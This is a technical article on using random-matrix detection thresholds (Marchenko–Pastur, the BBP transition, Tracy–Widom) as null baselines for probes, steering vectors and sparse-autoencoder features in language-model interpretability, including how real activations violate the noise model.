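# Random-matrix detection thresholds as null baselines for probes, steering vectors and dictionary features

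## What it means for a probe to find a real feature

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Much of the work is looking for features, which are properties of the input, such as the sentiment of a text, that a network represents internally in a form a researcher can pick out. The usual tools are linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. All of them return something even when there is nothing to find, so a claim to have found a feature needs a null baseline, which is the distribution of the method's score when the feature is absent. Random matrix theory, the branch of probability that deals with the eigenvalues of large random matrices, provides a possible baseline in the form of a formula for how strong a direction must be to stand out from noise at a given dimension and sample size. How useful the formula is depends on what "real feature"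 means, and researchers use the phrase in at least four senses.

### The methods, with one example

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer produces a vector of d numbers called an activation. The dimension d is 768 in GPT-2 small and 5,120 in Qwen3-14B.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for sentiment in activation vectors. They fed GPT-2 small short film reviews built from a template, with adjectives like "incredible" for positive reviews and "horrible" for negative ones, and recorded the activation at the adjective. The mean-difference direction is the average positive activation minus the average negative one. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict the property from the activations. The common choice, logistic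 regression, estimates the probability that a review with activation x is positive as 1/(1 + exp(−w·x − b)), and the probe's direction is the weight vector w scaled to length one. In the model's first layer, the cosine between these two directions was 0.991, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. A random direction had a cosine of 0.005 with each.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (*RAPTOR*, 2026) write the operation as h ← h + αv, where h is the activation, v the direction and α the strength. When Tigges and colleagues prompted a model with a glowing review and added larger and larger negative multiples of the sentiment direction, the continuations became steadily more negative.

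A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The researcher then searches the dictionary for a direction that is active on, say, hostile reviews and inactive elsewhere. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a decomposition is not unique, so another dictionary may split the same activations differently.

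### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who announces a "real" sentiment direction may be claiming any of the following:

1. The direction differs from sampling noise. Positive and negative reviews differ along it in general, and not merely in the reviews that happened to be in the sample.
2. The estimated direction is close to the true one. The measure of closeness is the overlap, the squared cosine between the two.
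3. Training created the direction. An untrained network of the same design would not have it.
4. The network uses the direction. Its outputs depend on how far the activations lie along it.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails.

Sampling noise is easy to rule out for sentiment. Gao and colleagues trained logistic probes on one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and tested them on held-out reviews. Accuracy at the best layer of each of six models was between 93% and 95%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

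But a direction can classify much better than chance and still be mostly noise. Suppose that d is 4,096, that the noise has variance 1 in every direction, and that the true class averages lie 2 units apart. A researcher computes the mean-difference direction from 512 positive and 512 negative reviews. Each coordinate of the difference picks up noise of variance 2/512, which adds up to 16 over all the coordinates, against a squared true difference of 4. The overlap is then about 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, so about four-fifths of the direction's squared length is noise. This direction still gets about 67% of new reviews right, compared with 84% for the true direction, and with a thousand test reviews, 67% is far above what luck would produce.

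Nobody knows the true direction in a real network, but repeating the estimate gives some indication of how close it is. Gao and colleagues show that, in an idealised Gaussian model, the cosine between directions estimated from two independent samples roughly equals the overlap of each with the true direction. They refitted the film-review probes twenty times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the training data. The cosine between the resulting directions, averaged across layers, was between 0.80 and 0.90 in the three models they tested. These figures overstate the agreement expected from independent samples, because any two runs share about four-fifths of their examples.

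Closeness to the true direction also assumes that a true direction exists. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares matched positive and negative accounts of the same everyday events in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. The average positive–negative difference was very reproducible. On events held out from the estimate, its median cosine with the original direction was 0.953 to 0.975. But that direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference, and part of the remainder depended systematically on the text's tone and intended audience. A well-estimated average can therefore capture rather little of the difference between any single pair of texts.

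An accurate direction may also not come from training. Even a network with random weights gives different tokens, such as "wonderful" and "dreadful", different vectors. A probe on the average of a review's token vectors can therefore detect which words the review contained, and with enough reviews a researcher could estimate the resulting direction to any precision. In the sentiment experiment of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probes on the language model BERT clearly did better than guessing, but their accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies.

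Even if training created the direction, the model may not use it for the task at hand. When the model counts the words in a review, for example, the sentiment direction may well still be present, but removing it should not change the count. Hu and colleagues distinguish information that a researcher can decode from information that later computation uses. They also distinguish causal relevance from causal role, since changing the output by intervening on a component shows that the component matters but not what it does. There is good evidence that the model uses the sentiment direction to classify sentiment. When Tigges and colleagues removed it, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on the Treebank reviews.

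The four claims are ordered only for convenience. An untrained network's output also depends on its activations, so a direction can causally affect the output even if training didn't create it.

### Null hypotheses and p-values

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an exact statement of what it would mean for the feature to be absent. For a sentiment probe, the null hypothesis might be that the labels are independent of the activations. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a score at least as high as the observed one. It is not the probability that the feature is absent. Researchers who reject the null hypothesis whenever p is at most 0.05 will raise a false alarm in at most 5% of the cases where the null hypothesis is true. The power of a test is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false.

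There is seldom a ready formula for how a probe or a steering vector would score under the null hypothesis, so researchers simulate it. They rerun the method B times with the feature removed, for instance with shuffled labels, and compute

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the observed score itself, so p can never fall below 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for B = 20 and 0.0099 for B = 100. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed score is one more draw from the same distribution, and it beats all the others with probability at most 1/(B + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) states that the formula is exact when the shuffles all differ from one another and from the original labelling. Leaving out the 1 makes p too small by about 1/B and sometimes exactly zero. In *Permutation p-values should never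 be zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2016) worried most about zeros when someone runs many tests at once. Correcting for this by multiplying p by the number of tests leaves a zero at zero.

The test is valid for any B, but a small B reduces its power. With B = 20, a single null score above the observed one raises p to 2/21, or 0.095. A steering vector that beats 97% of all random directions would therefore reach p ≤ 0.05 only 54% of the time, while with B = 1,000 it would almost always do so.

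A p-value is evidence only against its own null hypothesis. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to tell whether a question called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning. Its accuracy on held-out questions was 100%, with p < 0.0002, the lowest value that 5,000 label shuffles allow. They then steered the model along the differences between the class averages and compared the effect with that of 20 random directions of the same length. Five of the random directions did at least as well, giving p = 0.286. The two results are compatible because labels can be related to activations along a direction that has no special effect on behaviour. Each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so the probe may have recognised the dataset. Sahoo and colleagues argue that it did, since accuracy fell to chance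 once they regressed dataset identity out of the activations. This is weak evidence, because dataset and label were the same variable and removing one had to remove the other. With only 20 random directions, the steering test could also easily have missed a modest effect.

Multiple testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a researcher probes 28 layers at a significance threshold of 0.05 and there is nothing to find in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 76%, assuming the tests are independent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a well-known warning about this problem in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan without correcting for the number of tests. They found brain regions that seemed to predict emotion.

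The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The number of null runs limits how small p can be, so a lower threshold requires more runs. For 28 layers, p must be at most 0.0018, which takes at least 559 null runs. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, it takes more than 327,000. One reason to want a formula for the null distribution is that it removes this limit.

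### Why high dimension makes chance findings easy

Training accuracy deserves the least trust of any score. Take n activations in d dimensions and assume general position, which means that every subset of at most d of them is linearly independent. This is a weak condition; *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) gives examples of common random distributions that satisfy it with probability 1. There are 2ⁿ ways to label the points positive or negative. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a hyperplane through the origin can separate exactly C(n, d) of these labellings, where, in the form that *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives,

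C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the proof, which adds one point at a time. If a hyperplane that produces a given labelling of the old points can pass exactly through the new point, a slight tilt can put the new point on either side, so that labelling extends to two. Otherwise the new point's side is fixed, and the labelling extends to only one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(n, d−1) of the C(n, d) labellings extend to two, and C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1).

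Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the fraction of labellings that a hyperplane can separate. This happens to equal the probability that n−1 fair coin tosses produce at most d−1 heads, which makes its behaviour easy to see. With n ≤ d there are too few tosses to exceed the limit, and the fraction is 1. At n = 2d it is exactly one half. The change around that point is abrupt, because the number of heads rarely strays far from half the tosses; *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes the limit in high dimension as a step function. For d = 5,120, a hyperplane can separate random labels on 10,000 points 99% of the time, and on 10,500 points less than 1% of the time. (A probe with an intercept b gets one extra dimension, which hardly matters here.)

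When n is well below 2d, a probe's perfect fit to its training data is no evidence that it has found sentiment, because it would have fitted random labels too. Actual studies fall in this range. Sahoo and colleagues had 750 questions in 5,120 dimensions, and their 100% score is informative only because it comes from held-out questions. Gao and colleagues found that a linear classifier could fit a training set of film reviews without error at 26 of 28 layers. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a probe with 2,625 training examples in 5,376 dimensions and lists overfitting as a limitation. With too few examples, a probe can also miss a feature that is there. On one control task in the same paper, the score rose from 0.394 to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 852.

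Separability also leaves the estimated direction underdetermined, because many hyperplanes fit the training data perfectly. Plain logistic regression then has no finite solution, since scaling up a separating w always lowers the loss. Gao and colleagues add a penalty on the length of w for this reason.

*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's count to data that occupy far fewer than d dimensions, as activations might. The critical number of points becomes twice the dimension of the smallest linear space that a component of the data spans. If all reviews lay in a flat 50-dimensional subspace, random labels would stop being separable at around 100 reviews. A curved surface may not lower the critical number at all, because it can have few intrinsic dimensions and still span all d dimensions.

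Testing on held-out reviews removes most of this problem, because a probe that has memorised random labels does no better than chance on new reviews. But *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that linear probes can score well even on control tasks with random labels. If each word keeps its random label, the probe has already learned the labels of words that recur in the test set.

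Classical statistics was developed for data with few variables and many observations. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the newer theory for data with at least as many dimensions as observations. One lesson it draws is that a good estimate does not guarantee a valid measure of its uncertainty. The random-matrix threshold comes from this theory. Like Cover's theorem, it depends on the number of dimensions and the number of examples, and it doesn't take into account how the network was trained or what the network outputs. Which of the four claims can such a threshold test, and which need another baseline?

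## The detection threshold in a spiked covariance model

The random-matrix threshold is about data without labels. A researcher has n activations and asks whether they vary along some direction more than noise would. The standard tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions of greatest variance. Subtract the average activation and call the remaining vectors x₁, …, xₙ. Their sample covariance matrix is

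S = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)/n

and the variance of the sample along a direction v of length one is vᵀSv. The largest eigenvalue of S is the greatest variance along any direction, and its eigenvector is the direction that attains it. The other eigenvalues are the variances along further directions, each perpendicular to the ones before. Some direction always comes first, so PCA returns a top direction even from pure noise. A null baseline for PCA therefore has to give the size of the top eigenvalue when there is only noise.

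### Eigenvalues of pure noise

Suppose that every coordinate of every activation is an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero and variance σ². All d eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix then equal σ², because the variance is the same in every direction, but the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix can differ widely from σ². Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, simulate 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions with σ² = 1 and find many sample eigenvalues far above 1 and many far below it. They point out that someone who saw only these eigenvalues might conclude that the data had a low-dimensional structure.

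The spread comes from many small errors adding up. An off-diagonal entry of S is the sample covariance between two coordinates. Its true value is 0, but with n samples the estimate is typically off by about σ²/√n. Each row contains about d such errors, and their squares add up to about γσ⁴, where γ = d/n is the aspect ratio. The average squared eigenvalue equals the sum of all squared entries of S divided by d, which is about σ⁴(1 + γ), while the average eigenvalue is about σ². So the eigenvalues have a variance of about γσ⁴. More data does not shrink this spread if the dimension grows in proportion.

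The effect is even easier to see with fewer samples than dimensions, because S then has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, which still sum to about dσ². For 1,024 samples in 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,072 eigenvalues are zero, and the others average about 4σ².

The Marchenko–Pastur law, which dates from 1967, gives the whole distribution. As d and n grow with γ fixed, the density of eigenvalues at λ approaches

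f(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγσ²λ), with λ₋ = σ²(1 − √γ)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √γ)²

and is zero outside the range from λ₋ to λ₊. If γ is greater than 1, this density covers only a fraction 1/γ of the eigenvalues, and the rest are zero. The range is the noise bulk, and its upper end λ₊ is the noise edge. In the simulation with 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions, the bulk runs from 0.09 to 2.91.

The law describes only proportions of eigenvalues, so it would allow a few noise eigenvalues far above the edge. A separate theorem shows that the largest noise eigenvalue converges to the edge, λ₊, which is why the edge can serve as a baseline.

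### Adding one direction

Now let the activations vary more along one direction u than along all others. Write each of them as

x = σ(√ℓ·g·u + z)

where z is noise with variance 1 in every direction and g is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance becomes σ²(I + ℓuuᵀ). Statisticians call this a spiked covariance model, and the extra direction is the spike. The variance is σ²(1 + ℓ) along u and σ² in every perpendicular direction, so the strength ℓ is the excess variance divided by the noise variance.

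The number g is the feature's value on a given input, and it need not be Gaussian. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (Nadler, 2008) assumes only that g has a finite fourth moment, which allows features with just two values. The earlier film-review example, with noise variance 1 and class averages 2 units apart, has ℓ = 1, because each class average lies 1 unit from the overall average.

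It would be natural to expect the top sample eigenvalue to be close to the true variance σ²(1 + ℓ), and the spike to become visible once that variance passes the noise edge. Both guesses are wrong. As d and n grow with γ fixed:

- If ℓ is at most √γ, the top eigenvalue converges to σ²(1 + √γ)², just as it would without a spike, and the overlap between the top eigenvector and u converges to 0.
- If ℓ is greater than √γ, the top eigenvalue converges to σ²(1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ), which lies above the noise edge. The overlap converges to (1 − γ/ℓ²)/(1 + γ/ℓ).

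The detection threshold is therefore ℓ = √γ. The change at this point is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Their paper, *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2008, first published in 2005), proved the eigenvalue result for complex Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions and conjectured the same critical value for real data. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA for Spiked Random Matrices and Synchronization* (Perry, Wein and colleagues, 2016) credits Baik and Silverstein with establishing the real case in 2006. Similar thresholds occur outside PCA. *Testing in High-Dimensional Spiked Models* (Johnstone and Onatski, 2018) studies five classes of problems that cover much of classical multivariate analysis, and each has its own threshold below which no eigenvalue leaves the bulk.

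For 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions, the threshold is 0.71. When Bandeira and colleagues simulated a spike of strength 1.5, one eigenvalue lay above the bulk. Its predicted value is 3.33, although the true variance along u is only 2.5. With a strength of 0.5, the eigenvalue histogram looked the same as for pure noise.

### Where the threshold comes from

Baik and colleagues wrote that they did "not have an intuitive reason yet" for the critical value. Simpler derivations have since appeared, including one by Bandeira and colleagues that skips some technical details but needs little more than linear algebra.

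Set σ² = 1. Data with a spike are pure noise stretched along u, so S has the same eigenvalues as Z(I + ℓuuᵀ), where Z is the sample covariance matrix of the noise alone. Let λ be an eigenvalue of this product that is not an eigenvalue of Z, and let v be its eigenvector. Then

Zv + ℓZu(uᵀv) = λv

Solving for v, multiplying by uᵀ and cancelling uᵀv gives

uᵀ(λI − Z)⁻¹Zu = 1/ℓ

Next, expand u in the eigenvectors of Z. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction, so in high dimension each eigenvector accounts for about 1/d of the squared length of u. The left-hand side becomes an average over the noise eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d:

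T(λ) = (1/d) Σ λᵢ/(λ − λᵢ) = 1/ℓ

An eigenvalue leaves the bulk if this equation has a solution above the noise edge. Above the edge, every term of the average shrinks as λ grows, so T is greatest at the edge, where the Marchenko–Pastur law gives T = 1/√γ. The equation therefore has a solution above the edge only when 1/ℓ is less than 1/√γ, which means the spike strength ℓ must exceed √γ.

For these stronger spikes, the equation reduces to a quadratic with the solution

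λ = 1 + γ + ℓ + γ/ℓ = (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ)

The factor 1 + ℓ is the true variance along u. The factor 1 + γ/ℓ arises because PCA picks the direction with the greatest sample variance, and a direction tilted away from u captures some chance variance from the noise.

Nadler derives the overlap by a convenient choice of axes. Make u the first axis and rotate the others until the noise covariance among them is diagonal, with entries λ₂, …, λ_d. The only off-diagonal entries of S are then in the first row and column. Call them b₂, …, b_d; they are the chance covariances between the spike and each noise direction. The eigenvector for an eigenvalue λ is proportional to

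(1, b₂/(λ − λ₂), …, b_d/(λ − λ_d))

and its overlap with u is

1 / (1 + Σ bⱼ²/(λ − λⱼ)²)

If λ is far above the bulk, the denominators are large, so the sum is small and the overlap is close to 1. Near the edge, many noise eigenvalues are close to λ, and even small chance covariances tilt the eigenvector a long way. Each bⱼ² averages about λⱼ(1 + ℓ)/n, and in the limit the sum equals γ(1 + ℓ)/(ℓ² − γ), which gives the overlap formula above. At the threshold the sum is infinite, so the overlap is 0.

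The preprint by Bandeira and colleagues prints the denominator of the overlap formula as 1 + γ/ℓ² instead of 1 + γ/ℓ. Nadler's version, which has 1 + γ/ℓ, matches the limit that *A Guide for Sparse PCA* attributes to Johnstone and Lu. It also behaves correctly for strong spikes, where Nadler shows separately that the squared sine of the angle between the two directions is about γ/ℓ.

### Detection and recovery

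Take activations with d = 4,096 and a spike of strength ℓ = 3, so that the variance along u is four times the noise variance. The formulas give these limits for different sample sizes:

| Samples | γ | Threshold for ℓ | Noise edge | Top eigenvalue | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 | 4 | 25σ² | 25σ² | 0 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 2 | 9σ² | 9.33σ² | 0.24 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 4σ² | 5.33σ² | 0.67 |
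| 16,384 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.25σ² | 4.33σ² | 0.90 |

With 1,024 samples, the spike is well above the threshold and its eigenvalue lies outside the bulk, so the researcher can correctly report that the activations contain a direction with more variance than noise. But about three quarters of the estimated direction's squared length is noise, and the top eigenvalue is more than twice the true variance. (The misprinted formula would put the overlap at 0.38.) With sixteen times as many samples, the same spike gives an overlap of 0.90.

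Recovering a direction can therefore take far more data than detecting it. Detection requires n to be greater than d/ℓ², which is 456 samples here. An overlap of one half takes about 2,300 samples, and an overlap of 0.9 takes about 16,800, or 37 times as many as detection. If the sample size is fixed, accurate recovery instead requires a much stronger signal. With 1,024 samples, a spike becomes detectable at ℓ = 2 but needs ℓ = 37 for an overlap of 0.9. The overlap of a strong spike is roughly 1/(1 + γ/ℓ), so a high overlap requires ℓ to be large compared with γ, while detection only requires ℓ to exceed the square root of γ.

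An eigenvalue above the noise edge does not show that the estimated direction is close to the true one. To the extent that the model fits the data, however, a researcher can estimate how close it is without knowing the true direction. For example, if the top eigenvalue is 9.33σ² at γ = 4, solving the outlier formula gives ℓ = 3, and substituting this into the overlap formula gives 0.24.

### From an edge to a test

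The edge is a limit for infinitely large matrices. In a finite sample, the largest noise eigenvalue fluctuates around it, and a test with a known false-alarm rate needs the distribution of these fluctuations. For Gaussian noise, it is the Tracy–Widom distribution. In the form that Nadler gives, rescaled to noise of variance σ², the largest noise eigenvalue is approximately

(σ²/n) × [(√n + √(d−1))² + (√n + √(d−1))(1/√n + 1/√(d−1))^(1/3) × W]

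where W follows the Tracy–Widom distribution for real data. Its 95th percentile is about 0.98 and its 99th about 2.02.

With d = 4,096 and n = 1,024, the first term is 9.00σ², and W is multiplied by 0.034σ². A test at the 5% level therefore rejects the hypothesis of pure noise when the top eigenvalue exceeds about 9.03σ². This threshold is close to the edge because the fluctuations shrink in proportion to n^(−2/3). The formula makes simulated null runs unnecessary, although very small p-values are reliable only if the approximation holds far out in the tail.

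Baik and colleagues show that above the threshold, the top eigenvalue's fluctuations become Gaussian and shrink only in proportion to n^(−1/2). For real Gaussian data, their standard deviation is about σ²(1 + ℓ)√(2(1 − γ/ℓ²)/n). For the spike of strength 3 this is 0.13σ², so the top eigenvalue will usually lie between 9.1σ² and 9.6σ², and the test will detect the spike almost 99% of the time. A fluctuation of one standard deviation in either direction changes the estimate of the overlap from 0.24 to 0.19 or 0.27.

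However, a spike just above the threshold may still go undetected. A spike of strength 2.2 exceeds the threshold by 10%, yet its predicted eigenvalue is 9.02σ², slightly below the cut-off. The transition is sharp only in the limit, and in real samples the detection of a spike with strength near √γ depends on chance.

Nadler shows how this looks in single simulated data sets. In one, with 50 samples in 200 dimensions, he raised the noise level gradually. The overlap declined smoothly until the largest noise eigenvalue overtook the spike's eigenvalue, then collapsed at a strength of about 2.3, compared with a theoretical threshold of 2. In another, with 600 dimensions and a spike of strength 4, he added samples one at a time. The theoretical threshold is at about 38 samples, but at 77 samples a noise eigenvalue briefly came level with the spike's, and the top eigenvector temporarily stopped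 aligning with the true direction. Nadler warns that the same can happen in bootstrapping, which repeats an estimate on resampled data. When the signal is weak, some resamples will return a direction made of noise.

The test is also sensitive to errors in the noise variance σ². A 1% error moves the edge by 0.09σ², three times the gap between the edge and the cut-off. If the noise has the same variance in every direction, averaging the squares of all 4.2 million numbers in the data gives σ² to within about 0.1%, which is accurate enough for the test. If the variance differs between directions, there is no single σ² to estimate, and the edge moves.

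### What "below the threshold" means

When ℓ < √γ, the largest few eigenvalues have the same joint distribution in the limit with the spike as without it. A test based on the top eigenvalue then has power equal to its false-alarm rate, so a 5% test rejects the pure-noise hypothesis 5% of the time whether or not the spike is there. The top eigenvector doesn't help either, because its overlap with u tends to 0.

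Some researchers have concluded that detection is impossible below the threshold. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, call this "overly pessimistic". A weak spike slightly shifts the eigenvalues throughout the bulk. No single shift is noticeable, but a likelihood-ratio test can combine them. This test compares how probable the full set of eigenvalues is with a spike and without one. When σ² is unknown, the greatest power that any eigenvalue-based test with false-alarm rate α can attain is

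1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − √(−½[ln(1 − ℓ²/γ) + ℓ²/γ]))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The likelihood-ratio test comes close to this bound.

The formula supports the objection, but the remaining power is small. For a 5% test, power is 6.6% at half the threshold, 16% at nine-tenths of it, and 33% at 99% of it. Power approaches 100% as ℓ approaches √γ, but it is high only when ℓ is extremely close to √γ. With 1,024 of the film reviews in 4,096 dimensions, ℓ = 1 is half the threshold, so without the labels even the best eigenvalue-based test would hardly do better than chance.

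El Alaoui, Krzakala and Jordan (2018), in *Fundamental limits of detection in the spiked Wigner model*, distinguish strong detection, in which the probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss both go to zero as the data grow, from weak detection, in which a test only does better than guessing. If u is equally likely to point in any direction, √γ is the exact limit of strong detection. Onatski and colleagues considered only eigenvalues, but Perry and colleagues explain that this makes no difference, because the problem is the same after any rotation and so a test gains nothing by using other information.

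Knowing something about u can change this. If the spike is known to lie along a single coordinate (one neuron of the layer), the researcher can compare the variances of individual coordinates instead of using eigenvalues. With 1,024 samples, the variance of a pure-noise coordinate has a standard error of about 0.04σ², and the largest of 4,096 such variances will rarely exceed 1.2σ². A spike of strength 0.5 gives its coordinate a variance of about 1.5σ², which stands out clearly even though the threshold for PCA is 2.

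El Alaoui and colleagues study a less extreme case, in which the nonzero entries of u make up a fixed fraction of all coordinates. They use the spiked Wigner model, which adds a spike to a symmetric matrix of independent noise, and give the nonzero entries equal size and random signs. The eigenvalue threshold is still the limit of strong detection if more than about 9.2% of the entries are nonzero, but the limit is lower if fewer are. Researchers believe that no algorithm can reach this lower limit in polynomial time. Wigner and covariance models usually behave alike, and Dumitriu, Flynn and Wang (2026), in *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model*, note that their computational equivalence is widely conjectured but not proved in general.

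For covariance matrices, Perry and colleagues consider a spike whose direction has entries of equal size and random signs. If γ is at most 1/3, no test can reliably detect the spike below the eigenvalue threshold. If γ is at least 0.698, a test they construct can, but it is computationally inefficient and works only when the spike's direction has less variance than the other directions.

Failing to find an outlier therefore shows that PCA cannot separate a direction from noise with the given sample. The direction may still be present, and a method with more information might detect it. For probes, that information is more commonly labels than knowledge of which coordinates matter.

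### A mistake to avoid when stating the threshold

Authors measure the strength of a spike in different ways, and each has its own formula for the threshold:

| Quantity | Value at the threshold | With γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess variance divided by noise variance, ℓ | √γ | 2 |
| Excess variance, σ²ℓ | σ²√γ | 2σ² |
| True total variance along u, σ²(1 + ℓ) | σ²(1 + √γ) | 3σ² |
| Top sample eigenvalue | σ²(1 + √γ)² | 9σ² |

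Baik and colleagues use the total variance and set σ² = 1, so their critical value is 1 + √(d/n). They also write γ² for n/d, so their γ is the inverse of the √γ used here, and the two conventions are easy to mix up.

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) detects hallucinations in language models by feeding eigenvalue statistics of recent activations into a small classifier. It defines the spike strength θ as the excess variance, so the correct condition for an outlier is θ > σ²√γ. The paper instead gives θ > σ²(1 + √γ), which is the threshold for the total variance, and calls this equivalent to the true eigenvalue exceeding the noise edge, σ²(1 + √γ)². But that edge applies to sample eigenvalues, which noise inflates. At γ = 4 and σ² = 1, the correct condition is θ > 2, the paper's formula requires θ > 3, and its supposedly equivalent version requires θ > 8. A spike with θ =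 8 would have a sample eigenvalue of 13.5, well above the noise edge of 9. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) repeats the condition θ > σ²(1 + √γ).

How much each mistake matters depends on γ. Ettori reports results for windows of 30 tokens. For a single layer with 4,096 dimensions, √γ is then about 11.7. Adding 1 to this changes little, but confusing the threshold with the edge replaces 11.7 with about 160. With plenty of data, adding 1 matters much more. At γ = 0.25, it raises the threshold for ℓ from the correct 0.5 to 1.5.

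The mistaken formula probably doesn't affect the results of either work. The classifier in *EigenTrack* learns from measured eigenvalues and doesn't use the formula, and a compression method in Ettori's thesis correctly compares sample eigenvalues with the noise edge. But the formula would be far too strict as a null baseline. At γ = 0.25, it would exclude every spike with a strength between 0.5 and 1.5, although all of them produce an eigenvalue outside the bulk in a large enough sample.

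## Whether real activations fit the noise model

The threshold ℓ = √γ applies only to data that meet four assumptions, and language-model activations break all of them. The noise must have the same variance in every direction, the samples must be independent, extreme values must be rare, and only a few directions can stand out.

In the spiked covariance model, "noise" means everything in the activations other than the feature in question, including thousands of other features. It isn't measurement error, since the same text gives the same activations every time, apart from rounding. This noise isn't guaranteed to look like independent Gaussian draws.

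### Unequal variance

Suppose that half of all directions have variance 0.5 and half have variance 1.5, with no spikes. A researcher collects 409,600 activations in 4,096 dimensions, so γ = 0.01. The average variance is 1, which gives a Marchenko–Pastur edge of (1 + 0.1)² = 1.21. With this much data, the sample eigenvalues stay close to the true variances and form two groups, one between 0.43 and 0.57 and the other between 1.30 and 1.72. The whole upper group lies above 1.21, so the researcher would mistake 2,048 noise directions for features.

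Collecting more data doesn't help, because the computed edge falls towards 1 while the upper group approaches 1.5. With much less data, the two groups merge and far fewer eigenvalues exceed the threshold, but the test still fails. At γ = 4, the computed edge is 9.0 and the noise eigenvalues extend to 9.9. With 1,024 samples, the Tracy–Widom cut-off is about 9.03, so a false alarm is almost certain.

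In *Spectrum Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained small networks on five image datasets and took 4,096 activation samples at each of three depths. In simulated data with one spike, the second-largest eigenvalue was within about 1% of the noise edge, as expected. In the real activations, across all fifteen combinations of dataset and depth, it was 5.3 to 73 times the edge computed from the average bulk eigenvalue. Zhang and Wang conclude that the threshold has "no calibrated null" on such data, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

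Their simulations also show that a detection rule can miss spikes even when the noise fits the model. With d/n = 0.191, the theoretical threshold is 0.551 on their scale, where a value s corresponds to ℓ = s²/(1 − s²). Their rule flagged spikes only from about 0.7 (ℓ = 0.96 instead of 0.44), because it required the top eigenvalue to exceed the edge by a margin. At s = 0.6, the formula from the previous section gives a top eigenvalue only 1.3% above the edge. A Tracy–Widom cut-off would lie about 0.4% above the edge and would detect such a spike more often than not. The failure on real activations is more serious, because the noise model itself is wrong there.

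### Massive activations

In language models, the inequality can be extreme. Massive activations are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Models use them to create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention from other tokens largely regardless of content. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

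Leaving out the first token of each passage solves the problem in some models but not in others:

| Model | Share of variance on the first component, all tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The Llama result also depends on whether the text begins with the usual start marker, as it did for these figures. Without the marker, dropping the first token left the share at 91%.

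A direction this strong is a real spike that any test would detect, but it can distort the noise estimate. If a researcher estimates σ² by averaging the variance over all directions, a component with 99.9% of the variance inflates the estimate a thousandfold. With 50,000 activations from Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, the edge is 1.6 times the average variance, and a second direction would exceed it only if it held about 45% of all the variance outside the first component. At most two directions could do that, so the test would miss nearly all the real features. This is the opposite of the error in the earlier example, where the test reported thousands of features that didn't exist.

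The median eigenvalue is a safer basis for the estimate, because one huge eigenvalue hardly changes it. But the median doesn't help with unequal variances in general. In the two-variance example, half of the eigenvalues lie below 0.57 and half above 1.30, so no single number describes both groups.

Massive activations also break the assumption of light tails. Seddik (2026), in *How Does Attention Help?*, notes that the bulk and the outlier stay in the same place under non-Gaussian noise as long as each coordinate's noise has a bounded fourth moment. But if a coordinate is huge at one token in 128 and close to zero elsewhere, its fourth moment is about 128 times its squared variance, compared with 3 times for a Gaussian.

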